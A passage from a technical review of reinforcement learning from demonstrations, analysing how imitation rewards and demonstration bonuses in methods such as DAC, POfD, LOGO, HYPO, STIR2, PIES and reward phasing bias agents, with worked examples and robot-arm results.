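Suppose the demonstrated route takes 20 steps and D is 0.5 on each of them, which gives a total discounted penalty of 12.6. Stepping into a patch of lava beside the start would end the episode immediately. Even if D is only 0.01 for that step, the penalty is just 4.6. The agent does better by stepping into the lava unless D there is below about three in a million.

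The third reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive, but it is mostly negative for an untrained agent, whose behavior the discriminator can easily tell apart from the demonstrator's. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents trained with this reward commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

### Rewards for the time after an episode

DAC adds an artificial final state, called an absorbing state, to every demonstration and every attempt by the agent. The agent stays there forever, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other, instead of assuming that nothing after the end of an episode counts. The code marks the absorbing state with an extra input that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

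This removes the advantage of looping in the example above. For a perfect imitator, D is 0.5 in the absorbing state too, so with the positive reward the agent receives 0.69 per step forever, for a total of 69.3. A loop replaces one of these rewards with 0 and reduces the total to 68.6. The lava also becomes less attractive. With the negative reward, the demonstrated route now gives a total of −69.3, while stepping into the lava gives −4.6 at once and −68.6 afterwards, a total of −73.2.

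Kostrikov and colleagues tested the change on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another. People provided the 600 demonstrations by controlling the gripper in virtual reality. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely. DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators, although their movements were noisy and may not have been optimal.

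The weakness of this remedy is that all episodes end in the same absorbing state. If a robot opens the wrong door and the episode ends, it receives the same reward from then on as a robot that opened the right one. With the positive reward, the mistake lowers the return by at most 0.69 out of about 69. The correct door is still better, but only by 1%, and errors in the critic's estimates can easily hide a difference that small.

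Jena and colleagues argue that log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward, is enough by itself. In their idealised version, a demonstrated action gets a reward of R and any other action gets −R. An agent that alternates forever between the two kinds of action just before the goal gets a return of about −0.5R, compared with R for finishing. Ending the episode with a wrong action gives −R.

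The experiments compared the rewards in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 demonstrations of about 10 steps each. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure, for instance when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives the success rates over three training runs, with 20 attempts for each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
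|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive reward clearly failed. The neutral reward's lead over the negative one is much less certain, because 97% against 93% is a difference of two or three attempts out of 60. With a fixed negative reward and no demonstrations, the agent solved Empty every time, because ending the episode there is the same as completing the task.

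The theoretical argument for neutral rewards assumes that demonstrated actions always earn R. A real discriminator gives those actions a reward of 0 once the agent matches the demonstrator, and often gives an untrained agent negative rewards on nearly every step. These grid worlds also all have a task to finish, so they don't test environments such as Hopper, where the agent has to keep an episode going. Kostrikov and colleagues expect early negative rewards to cause the most trouble in such environments.

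A large enough task reward can outweigh survival bias. With a reward of 100 for success and γ = 0.99, the earlier threshold of 1 per step applies, so an imitation reward of 0.69 per step makes hovering worthwhile only if its weight is above 1.44. Many experiments use a task reward of 1, which lowers that weight to 0.0144. The discriminator provides some protection against hovering, because its reward for a step falls as the agent repeats that step more often than the demonstrator did.

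### How the weight decides between imitation and improvement

Even an imitation reward without survival or termination bias still favours the demonstrator's behaviour. POfD (policy optimization from demonstration), the method of Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, makes this explicit. Apart from a small bonus for randomness, it maximises

task return − λ × divergence between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrations

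Behaviour means the discounted frequency of each state and action. The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and log 2, or about 0.69, for two that don't overlap. A discriminator can estimate it, because two sets of behaviour that are easy to tell apart have a large divergence. In practice, Kang and colleagues add −λ log(1 − D), the positive reward from the table, to the task reward on each step. Their formula has log D instead of log(1 − D) because they write D for the probability that the step came from the agent.

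Suppose a robot can pick up a mug by the rim or by the handle. Both methods take 10 steps and have no steps in common. The demonstrator always uses the rim and succeeds 60% of the time, while the handle would succeed 90% of the time. Success earns a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Always using the rim scores 60, with no penalty. Always using the handle scores 90 − 0.69λ, which is lower than the rim's score if λ is above 43.

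The agent can also mix the two methods. If q is the share of attempts that use the handle, the score is highest at

q = (K − 2)/(K − 1), where K = exp(60/λ)

or at q = 0 if K is below 2. This gives:

| λ | Share of handle grasps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 30 | 84% | 85% |
| 60 | 42% | 73% |
| 90 | 0% | 60% |

At λ = 90, the agent does no better than its demonstrator, no matter how long it trains. This is objective bias, because the best policy for the combined objective includes the bad grasp.

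Unlike a fixed bonus, the penalty in this example does some harm however small it is. Even at λ = 10, the agent should still use the rim about once in 400 attempts. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019) give the general reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*. At the best policy for the task, a small change in behaviour reduces task return by almost nothing. If the demonstrator is suboptimal, however, a small change towards the demonstrator usually reduces the divergence noticeably, so the combined score improves when the agent moves slightly away from the best policy.

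The weight on the imitation reward is also difficult to compare between tasks, because the agent receives the imitation reward on every step and a sparse task reward only occasionally. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an imitation reward that averages 0.69 per step can add up to 69 even with a weight of 0.1, while the total task reward may be 1.

### POfD's results, and three less favourable reruns

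Kang and colleagues' proof that demonstrations speed up improvement only requires the demonstrator to be better than the agent early in training. They expect the agent to explore by itself later and possibly overtake the demonstrator.

Their experiments supported this. They gave the agent a single trajectory from a partly trained policy on most tasks, and replaced the usual detailed rewards with sparse ones. In the walking and running tasks, for example, the agent received 1 each time it had moved forward a set distance. The expert in the table below trained on the original rewards, which Kang and colleagues also used to score most of the agents. (Reacher, which used 15 demonstrations, is scored on its sparse reward.)

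| Task | Demonstration | Expert | POfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −165 | −98.8 | −98.4 |
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 |
| Walker2d | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |
| Reacher | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

POfD matched or exceeded the expert on all these tasks, so the weight on its imitation reward evidently didn't restrict the agent to copying the demonstration. In Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the positive imitation reward also encourages the agent to stay upright, which may account for some of the gain. This can't explain the gain in Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent reached the goal in about 98 steps, compared with the demonstrator's 165.

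Later groups that compared POfD with their own methods got much worse results from it. Jing and colleagues report a score of −69 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from a demonstration that scored 1,942. They attribute this to the difficulty of training a discriminator and a policy together. The low score is poor evidence of over-reliance on demonstrations, because an agent that stayed too close to the demonstrator should have scored near 1,942.

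*Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022) found that POfD learned from its demonstrations but did not reach the best policy, and attributes this to the demonstrations' permanent influence. *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that POfD beat pure imitation on HalfCheetah but only roughly matched it on Hopper, Walker and Ant. These results look like over-reliance on the demonstrations.

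Differences in the task rewards may explain part of the disagreement. Rengarajan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 on every step once the robot had moved a certain distance from the start. After that point, moving faster earned their agent no extra reward, whereas Kang and colleagues' agent received more reward the further it went. A λ that works with one of these rewards could be far too large with the other.

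### Limits on distance instead of penalties

Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint. The agent maximises only the task return, but its behaviour must stay within a distance d of the demonstrations. If the best policy is within that distance, the constraint doesn't change which policy is best.

In the mug example, a limit of 0.22 on the divergence would allow the agent to use the handle in about half its attempts. Only a limit of 0.69 would allow it to use the handle every time, and that limit would exclude no policy. Jing and colleagues found the same difficulty on HalfCheetah, where a tight limit lowered the final score and a loose one made the demonstrations useless. So they start with a small limit, d, and increase it by a fixed percentage at each update.

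This also balances the two goals automatically. At each update, the algorithm calculates how strongly it has to pull the policy towards the demonstrations to satisfy the constraint. That strength plays the role of λ, and it is 0 whenever the constraint doesn't affect the update. The designer still has to choose the initial d and how fast it grows. On Ant, the method scored 2,646, 36% more than the demonstrator. A penalty that used the same measure of distance, but whose weight shrank during training, scored −117.

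LOGO (Learning Online with Guidance Offline), the method of Rengarajan and colleagues, separates the task from the demonstrations. Each update has two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the task reward alone, without moving it further than a limit δ.
2. Move the result as close to the demonstrator as possible, without moving it further than a second limit, δₖ.

Both limits use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two policies' action probabilities are. Early in training, the task reward is nearly always 0 and most of the learning comes from the second step. LOGO leaves δₖ unchanged for a set number of updates. After that, it multiplies δₖ by 0.95 (0.9 in some tasks) whenever the average return exceeds the average of the previous 10 updates.

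On HalfCheetah, δₖ starts at 0.2 and δ stays at 0.01. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the second step can initially move the policy about 4.5 times as far as the first. After 59 reductions the two steps are equally large, and after 149 the second is a tenth as large. The demonstrator's influence therefore eventually disappears, which never happens with a fixed λ. The reductions should continue even if the agent stops improving, because random variation alone should push the return above its recent average about half the time.

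Rengarajan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the second step can reduce the return once the demonstrator no longer helps. The limit shrinks with δₖ but is too loose to be useful in practice. With γ at 0.99 and δₖ at 0.01, the limit is three times the highest possible return.

The demonstrators were partly trained policies that scored 1,370 on Hopper, 2,658 on HalfCheetah and 2,449 on Walker2d. With sparse rewards, LOGO came close to experts trained on detailed rewards, while GAIL at best matched the demonstrators. The most informative test used Hopper and changed only the schedule for δₖ. The agent stayed close to the demonstrator's score when δₖ was never reduced, but its performance rose as soon as reductions began, whether after 500 or 1,000 updates. This suggests that the pull towards the demonstrator, rather than a lack of exploration, had been holding the agent back.

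LOGO also learned from a poor demonstrator on a task where a small wheeled robot had to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. The demonstrator nearly always crashed because it had learned in a simpler simulator with no obstacles and had no sensor to detect them. Its average reward was −0.88, where a collision gives −1 and success gives 1. LOGO compared the agent's policy with the demonstrator's using only the position and direction that both could observe, and the agent learned to steer to the target and avoid the obstacle.

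### A guide that learns from the agent

Yang and colleagues developed HYPO in response to both POfD and LOGO. They argue that once an agent outperforms a suboptimal demonstrator, continued guidance makes its policy "excessively conservative". This criticism is fair for POfD with a large fixed λ, as the mug example shows, but it applies less clearly to LOGO, whose guidance fades. Yang and colleagues accept that the shrinking limit helps LOGO, but object that the fixed demonstrator still slows learning in the later stages.

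HYPO trains a second policy, the guider, and penalises the agent for differing from it. The guider first copies the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. Later, it learns increasingly from the agent's own experience, so the penalty no longer pulls the agent back to the demonstrator. The researchers chose this over simply removing the guidance because they expect an agent with only sparse rewards to become unstable and lose what it has learned.

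A discriminator controls this shift. An agent's step that it scores at D = 0.9 has a weight of 10 in the guider's training, while one at D = 0.1 has a weight of about 1.1. The guider therefore learns mainly from the agent's steps that still look like demonstrations. The weight on the demonstrations falls during training. This decline depends on an assumed share of demonstrator-like steps in the agent's data, which Yang and colleagues increase over time instead of measuring.

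HYPO outperformed GAIL, POfD and LOGO on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant. In a football game that rewards the agent only for scoring, and in a drone simulation with obstacles, it came close to an expert trained on detailed rewards. Its final performance depended little on the number or quality of the demonstrations. HYPO both changes its guider and reduces the weight of its penalty during training, so its lead over POfD doesn't show how much the changing guider contributes.

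The problem also occurs without a discriminator. *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations* describes it in agents that first learn from demonstrations and then train online with a KL penalty for departing from the policy they learned. The penalty keeps training stable, but it can also prevent the agent from exploring enough to improve on imperfect demonstrations.

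## Reducing the bonus during training

In the LOGO experiment on Hopper, the agent began to outperform its demonstrator as soon as the pull towards the demonstrations weakened. A designer can likewise use a reward bonus to start learning and then reduce it to zero. Bujalance and Moutarde describe this as two rounds of training. The first includes bonuses and may lead to the wrong policy, but the second uses only the task reward, so its best policy is the right one however large the bonus was.

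Unlike the policy invariance theorem, this argument applies to any form of bonus. But it only establishes the agent's objective in the second round. What the agent carries over from the first round can still preserve the old bias.

### What carries over when the bonus ends

The policy carries over when the bonus is reduced. If the agent learned the 50-step route to the ball because of the bonus and has stopped exploring, it will keep taking that route even though the 20-step route is better again, so the objective bias has become finite-training bias.

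The replay buffer also keeps old rewards, so a stored bonus continues to influence the agent after the designer stops adding it to new rewards. The designer has to correct the stored rewards too.

Even then, the critic's Q-values still contain the old bonus. Take the earlier four-step demonstration, with a bonus of 33 on each of the first three steps, and suppose the critic has learned it fully. The algorithm now drops the bonus and replays the steps from first to last, with α = 1 and γ = 0.99:

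| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 195.0 | 163.7 | 132.0 | 100 |
| One pass after removal | 162.0 | 130.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Two passes | 129.4 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |
| Three passes | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |

The correction starts at the last step, which never had a bonus, and moves back one step per pass. Values in a loop take longer to correct. For example, if the bonus taught the agent to go back and forth between two states, each state's inflated value is based on the other's. Each update then lowers the values by only 1%, so halving them takes 69 updates.

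### How STIR2 reduces its bonus

STIR2 ties the size of the bonus to how well the agent is doing. If ζ is the share of the last 100 episodes that succeeded, the current bonus is

b(1 − ζ)

With b = 8, an agent that never succeeds gets 8 per bonus step, one that succeeds half the time gets 4, and one that always succeeds gets no bonus. The bonus goes back up if the success rate drops.

An agent that never reaches a 100% success rate would keep some of the bonus forever, so Bujalance and Moutarde add a second decay. If the success rate hasn't improved for 5,000 iterations, the bonus falls linearly to zero. From then on, the algorithm sets the reward to 0 for every non-final transition it samples from the buffer. This removes all the old bonuses at once, and it works because a sparse task reward appears only on the final transition. In a task that subtracts 1 point per step, the same rule would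 delete part of the task reward, so the designer would have to store the task reward and the bonus separately.

The full STIR2 algorithm also has a behaviour cloning loss and an extra reward for actions that turned out better than expected. Neither shrinks as b does, so the argument about two rounds of training fully applies only to the simpler version without them.

### Where the condition b·L ≤ R comes from

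A bonus that shrinks with success could, in principle, make it profitable to fail now and then to keep the bonus high. Suppose the agent succeeds in n out of N episodes, each success earns the bonus on L steps, and there is no discounting. The total reward is

f(n) = n[R + bL(1 − n/N)] = n(R + bL) − n²bL/N

This is a parabola. Its slope is R + bL − 2nbL/N, which is zero when

n/N = ½ + R/(2bL)

If the right-hand side is at least 1, which is true exactly when b·L ≤ R, the total keeps rising until the success rate reaches 100%. If the bonuses add up to three times the task reward, the total peaks at a success rate of two-thirds. With R = 100, an agent would then collect about 13,300 over 100 episodes by failing a third of them, but only 10,000 by always succeeding.

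With discounting, the same reasoning gives

b(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹) ≤ γᴸR

so the discounted bonuses in the window can't be worth more than the discounted task reward. Bujalance and Moutarde always use the largest b that this allows.

An ordinary agent is unlikely to learn to fail now in order to raise its bonus in later episodes, because its return covers only one episode and its state doesn't include the success rate. Within an episode, success earns a higher return than failure however large b is. This may be why exceeding the limit did little harm in the experiments.

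### What the condition doesn't prevent

The condition limits the total bonus, but it doesn't keep b below (1 − γ)R, the threshold above which longer routes give a higher return than shorter ones. With R = 100, L = 10 and γ = 0.99, the condition allows b up to about 9.5, while the threshold is 1.

The decay does eventually bring the bonus below the threshold. If b starts at the largest value allowed, longer routes stop paying once the failure rate 1 − ζ is below γ⁻ᴸ − 1. For R = 100 and L = 10, this gives:

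| γ | Largest b allowed | Bonus above which longer routes pay | Success rate at which they stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.96 | 7.9 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |

Bujalance and Moutarde give a limit of 8 for L = 10, which implies a γ of about 0.96. In their experiments, longer routes therefore probably stopped increasing the agent's return once it succeeded about half the time. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose success rate levels off at 80% still gets a bonus of 1.9, and only the second decay removes its incentive to take a longer route.

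### Old bonuses while the decay is under way

The table assumes that every stored transition carries the current bonus. In the published algorithm, stored bonuses don't change until the current bonus reaches zero. A transition stored with a bonus of 9 keeps it after the current bonus falls to 1. If a tenth of the sampled copies of a step carry 9 and the rest carry 1, the critic learns an effective bonus of 1.8. The effective bonus therefore falls more slowly than scheduled, and the lag is largest for the demonstrations loaded at the start.

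A designer can avoid the lag by storing a marker instead of the bonus and calculating the reward when the algorithm samples the transition, much as DAC does with its discriminator. But then each change in the bonus shifts all the critic's targets at once. Bahrpeyma discusses this trade-off for shaping rewards in general and proposes a compromise that loses some data, in which the designer holds the shaping fixed for a while, then changes it and empties or reweights the buffer. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options.

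Fading a potential-based reward has a pitfall of its own. It seems safe to multiply such a reward by a shrinking weight w, because the reward doesn't change the best policy at any fixed weight. But Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee needs

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

and not wₖ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], where wₖ is the weight at step k. With the second formula, the agent gains a state's potential at the old weight on arrival and loses it at the new, lower weight on leaving. It keeps the difference, (wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Φ(s), which is a small bonus for visiting states with high potential. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the problem, since wΦ is then an ordinary fixed potential within each episode. Stored transitions still need their rewards recalculated at the current weight.

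### PIES: fading advice out of action selection

Behboudian and colleagues keep the bonus out of the reward altogether. Their method, PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), learns two sets of values. Q(s, a) estimates future task reward as usual, while a second function, written here as A(s, a), estimates how much reward from the adviser the agent would collect. The agent chooses the action with the highest

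Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. The stored rewards and the targets for Q never include the advice, so they don't need to be corrected after it ends.

The advice still affects Q indirectly. The experiments used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the agent's current policy, and that policy partly follows the advice. Q can converge to the correct values only after ξ has decayed, and only if the agent is still exploring by then. On the smallest test grid, the rate of random actions also falls to 0 during training, so the designer has to coordinate its schedule with that of ξ.

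How long bad advice misleads the agent depends heavily on γ. On the two-by-two grid described earlier, stepping away from the goal earns 1 from the bad adviser and delays the task reward of 1 by two steps, so it looks better as long as γ² + ξ > 1. The experiment used a γ of 0.3, so this holds only while ξ is above 0.91, or for the first tenth of the schedule. If γ were 0.99, the agent would avoid the goal until ξ fell to 0.02, or for 98% of the schedule.

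In the experiment, PIES found the best route despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned a little faster than an agent without any. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer can't do this without knowing how good the advice is.

The experiments on the larger tasks used only good advice. These tasks were the 20-by-20 grid from the original tests of dynamic potential-based advice, and Cart Pole with advice to push the cart in the direction the pole is leaning. PIES learned faster on both than plain Sarsa and the corrected form of dynamic potential-based advice, with C set to 100 and 200, chosen after testing several values. The evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice therefore comes only from a four-square grid with an unusually low γ.

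None of these tests used demonstrations, but a demonstration bonus could serve as the advice. On a robot arm, maximising Q + ξA would involve the same search problem as using an action-dependent potential.

### Reward phasing: from imitation to the task

Bajaj, Sharon and Stone (2022), in *Task Phasing*, fade out a learned imitation reward. They obtain it by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a discriminator on the demonstrations, as GAIL does. If R_d is the imitation reward and R is the task reward, the agent trains on

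(1 − β)R_d + R

where β rises from 0 to 1. In the experiments, β goes up every 200 episodes, whether or not the agent has mastered the current mixture. They also tried switching the imitation reward on and off at random, with the same average strength, but this usually worked less well.

Their main theorem concerns the best policy for each mixture. As β rises, the task return of that policy never falls. To see why, write T for a policy's expected task return and D for its expected imitation return. Let π be the best policy at β and π′ the best policy at some later β′. Each is at least as good as the other under its own mixture:

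(1 − β)D(π) + T(π) ≥ (1 − β)D(π′) + T(π′)

(1 − β′)D(π′) + T(π′) ≥ (1 − β′)D(π) + T(π)

Adding the two lines and cancelling terms gives (β′ − β)[D(π) − D(π′)] ≥ 0, so π′ imitates no better than π. The second line then implies that π′ earns at least as much task reward as π. The proof does not depend on R_d being an imitation reward, so the result also applies to a fixed demonstration bonus with a shrinking weight.

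The theorem still allows sudden jumps. With a bonus of 1 × (1 − β) on the 50-step demonstration, the demonstrated route is best until β reaches about 0.45, and its task return is 61. After that, the best route is the 20-step one, which has a task return of 83. An agent trained on the 50-step route has to discover the shorter one at that point.

The convergence guarantee of Bajaj and colleagues depends on a learning algorithm that can find the best policy within a limited KL divergence of the current one. If the best policy changes gradually with β, small enough reductions in β keep the next best policy within reach, and training ends at the best policy for the task. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail with suboptimal demonstrations. In their example, the demonstrator goes right, and going right earns an imitation reward of 2, but going left earns 1 more task reward. The best policy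 switches from always going right to always going left when β falls below 0.5. In the worst case, learning the new policy is then as hard as starting from scratch.

Their remedy is to reward randomness in the policy, as SAC does. For a single choice like this one, with τ as the weight on randomness, the agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp((1 − 2β)/τ)):

| β | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
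| 0 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | over 99.9% |

With τ = 1, the change is gradual, but the agent still goes right 27% of the time after the imitation reward is removed. With τ = 0.1, it ends up going left almost every time, but most of the change happens between β = 0.4 and β = 0.6, so β has to change in small steps there. Bajaj and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the step size, the learning rate and the weight on randomness. Reducing all three during training made the method stable.

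Bajaj and colleagues tested reward phasing on three simulated tasks, with three runs each. In the first, a robot arm had to carry a block to a target. In the second, it had to push a block so that it slid to a target out of reach. Reward phasing beat the demonstrator on both tasks, and it also beat three competing methods, including that of Nair and colleagues. The third task was a capture-the-flag game between two tanks. The agent stole the flag about five times per episode but didn't outperform the demonstrator. Bajaj and colleagues think it was stuck in a local optimum. They had expected this kind of trouble, because an imitation reward that favours guarding one's own flag makes it harder to learn to attack.

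They left out GAIL, DAC and POfD because earlier papers had found them weaker than the methods they included. No agent in the comparison kept its imitation reward until the end of training, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from withdrawing it.

### Withdrawing too early or too late

The three methods differ in what starts the reduction and in how much the designer has to tune:

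| Method | What reduces the bonus or advice | Main settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| STIR2 | A higher success rate, then 5,000 iterations without improvement | b, L, the waiting period, the speed of the second decay |
| PIES | The end of each episode | C, the learning rate for the advice values |
| Reward phasing | Every 200 episodes | Step size, episodes per step, weight on randomness, scale of the imitation reward |

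Removing the bonus too early should do the least damage in STIR2, because the demonstrations stay in the buffer with their final reward of 100. The agent can still learn from that reward through ordinary off-policy learning from demonstrations, though more slowly. The rule for starting the second decay is a weakness, because an agent that has never succeeded also has a success rate that isn't improving. In the experiments, 5,000 iterations correspond to about 10,000 environment steps, or 100 full-length episodes. If the first success takes longer than that, the bonus could disappear before it has helped. Bujalance and Moutarde train the agent on the demonstrations before any practice, which makes this less likely.

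With PIES, a C that is too small wastes good advice, though the agent keeps the Q-values it has learned so far. Removing the bonus too early is riskier in reward phasing. Bajaj and colleagues use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an on-policy algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates, so it has no buffer of old rewards or stored demonstrations. If the agent isn't yet reaching the goal when the imitation reward fades, it has to search for a sparse reward with only its current policy to help.

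Withdrawing the bonus too late wastes training in all three methods, and the problem is worse if training ends before the bonus is gone. In STIR2 and reward phasing, the Q-values or the policy may still be optimal for the wrong reward. With PIES, the designer can set ξ to 0 at any time and use Q alone, though the Sarsa estimates will still reflect the policy that followed the advice.

Waiting for good performance before each reduction avoids removing the bonus too early, but the reduction may then never finish. Bajaj and colleagues had this problem with temporal phasing, their other method, which gradually hands control from the demonstrator to the agent. They increased the agent's share of control only when performance passed a threshold. On the two robot arm tasks, that share stalled at about 50% on average, because a single wrong action, such as opening the gripper, could ruin an attempt.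 STIR2's second decay prevents this by removing the bonus even if the agent is still failing.

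## Results from simulated robot arms

Two linked studies test fixed demonstration bonuses directly, both in simulation. In 2021, Bujalance Martin and colleagues tested SACR2 on a ball-reaching task. Bujalance and Moutarde extended the tests to three tasks in January 2022 and to eight in 2023, when they also added the decay.

### One task, four runs

Plain SAC can solve the reaching task on some runs, so the 2021 study mainly measured how quickly and reliably each method solves it. The baseline was SAC with demonstrations in its replay buffer and no bonus. A motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm, supplied 200 demonstrations at the start, then about 800 more over 130,000 training iterations to keep demonstrations at 10% of the buffer. The agent took two simulator steps per iteration, about 260,000 in all. Each result is an average over four runs.

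Bujalance Martin and colleagues added SACR2 and several older ideas to this baseline one at a time. An n-step loss, which trains the critic on the rewards of the next five steps instead of one, had the largest effect. The bonus had the second-largest, ahead of a behaviour cloning loss. An agent with all three learned fastest, but it reached 90% success only slightly sooner than an agent with just the two losses, and the two agents performed about equally after that. This makes sense because the n-step loss and the bonus both carry the final reward back over several steps at once.

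A bonus of 1 made practically no difference. Bonuses of 5 and 10 both helped, with no significant difference between them as long as the agent's own successes also received the bonus. When only the demonstrations received it, training became unstable, more so at 10 than at 5.

The bonus biases the objective toward longer routes when it exceeds a threshold, which is 1 if γ is 0.99 and 4 if γ is about 0.96, the value implied by the 2023 paper's figures. For both values of γ, the bonus that didn't help learning was within the threshold, and the two that helped were above it. The study didn't test any bonus between 1 and 5, so one in that range may speed up learning without biasing the objective.

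SACR2 also learned without demonstrations, by giving the bonus only to its own successes. It solved the task in all four runs, while plain SAC solved it in two of four. This is only weak evidence that SACR2 is better, because if the two methods were equally good and six of the eight runs succeeded, all four SACR2 runs would still succeed about one time in five (6/28). Relabelling can help an agent learn more from its first success, by leaving a series of rewarded steps in the buffer instead of one, but it can't help the agent find that success.

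Some training on the demonstrations before any practice helped, but a lot of it (10,000 iterations on 800 demonstrations) lowered performance. Bujalance Martin and colleagues suspect that the agent forgot what it had learned from the demonstrations once it encountered its own, poorer attempts. If so, the drop was not caused by over-reliance on the demonstrations.

### From three tasks to eight

The 2022 experiments added two tasks, pushing a button and flipping a switch, with three runs per method. The bonus clearly beat the baseline on reaching and on the button, but the gain on the switch was much smaller. When Bujalance and Moutarde provided 100 demonstrations instead of about 1,000, the baseline struggled on some runs while the agent with the bonus remained competitive. When they replaced SAC with DDPG, the agent made no progress with demonstrations in the buffer alone, but it learned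 when they added the bonus.

The 2023 study covers four tasks from RLBench, which includes the reaching task, and four from Meta-World, which uses a simulated arm with seven joints. The table gives the final success rate and the number of training iterations needed to reach it, averaged over three runs. The bonus in these results includes the decay.

| Task | Buffer only | Bonus | n-step loss | Cloning loss |
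|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench: reach a ball | 100%, 95k | 100%, 70k | 100%, 70k | 100%, 95k |
| RLBench: push a button | 60%, 170k | 95%, 140k | 95%, 140k | 70%, 170k |
| RLBench: flip a switch | 40%, 160k | 90%, 120k | 95%, 120k | 80%, 160k |
| RLBench: slide a block | 75%, 300k | 75%, 300k | 80%, 300k | 75%, 300k |
| Meta-World: sweep a block | 0%, 50k | 30%, 50k | 30%, 50k | 40%, 50k |
| Meta-World: close a drawer | 100%, 15k | 100%, 15k | 100%, 10k | 100%, 10k |
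| Meta-World: press a button | 80%, 25k | 85%, 15k | 90%, 15k | 100%, 5k |
| Meta-World: reach a ball | 90%, 25k | 90%, 25k | 95%, 15k | 95%, 15k |

The bonus raised final success on four tasks, shortened training on a fifth (the RLBench reaching task), and made no difference on the other three. It never did worse than the baseline, but never beat the better of the two rival losses. Bujalance and Moutarde describe their results as comparable to those of earlier methods, and report that only STIR2, which adds the rival losses to the bonus, outperformed them all.

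On block sliding, the agent with the bonus still failed a quarter of the time. The bonus probably did not cause these failures, since the agent without it failed just as often.

### What happened without decay

An agent whose bonus fades can't be used to measure the effect of a permanent one. In their 2022 experiments, Bujalance and Moutarde kept the bonus fixed throughout training. On the reaching task with SAC, raising the bonus b above 7 brought no further gain and even reduced performance, because training became less stable, particularly towards the end. With DDPG, the gains stopped at 3. On the button task, increasing the bonus helped up to the largest value tested.

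This is the most direct evidence in these studies that too large a fixed bonus can do harm. It is not yet evidence of over-reliance on demonstrations, because the planner's demonstrations all end in success, and an agent that copied them more closely should succeed more often.

### Why larger bonuses made training less stable

One possibility is that the bonus changed which policy is best. The arm would then earn more reward by lengthening a short route until it fills the bonus window, but not by lengthening it further. It would still complete the task, so the change should make successes slower. It would explain failures only if the extra steps are risky.

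Label bias explains failures better. The bonus is assigned by counting back from the moment of success, but the critic learns from single transitions, and the 22 numbers that describe the arm and the ball don't include the time. Suppose b = 8, L = 10 and γ = 0.96, and a share w of the stored transitions near the ball carry the bonus because success followed. The critic then estimates that a step near the ball earns 8w on average, and that staying there forever is worth 8w/0.04, or 200w. Touching the ball earns 100, so once w is above one half, the critic values hovering more than finishing, even though the rule gives the bonus for at most ten steps.

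An agent that acts on this estimate runs out of time. Its failed episode enters the buffer with rewards of 0, w falls, and touching the ball looks better again. The agent could repeat this cycle and never succeed reliably. The problem would appear late in training, when most stored attempts are successes. It would also be worse with a larger bonus, because hovering looks attractive once w exceeds 4/b. Both predictions match what Bujalance and Moutarde observed, and a fading bonus would remove the cause. This explanation remains a conjecture until someone checks whether the failing arms were hovering.

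The difference between SAC and DDPG also suggests that the learning process causes the harm. Both algorithms have the same combined reward and, apart from SAC's preference for some randomness, the same best policy. If a changed optimum were the cause, the harm should begin at about the same b for both, but it began at 7 for one and 3 for the other.

Too little training is a less likely cause, because the instability was worst towards the end of training. Running the agents for twice as long would test this. Another test would be to remove the bonus late in training, correct the stored rewards and measure how quickly the success rate recovers.

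### The length of the window

Bujalance and Moutarde varied L and b on one RLBench task and counted the training steps needed to reach a set success rate. Both settings seemed to have a best value, which for b was the largest the limit allows. With a short window, spreading the reward depends mostly on the Bellman updates, while a long window rewards early movements that may have had little to do with success.

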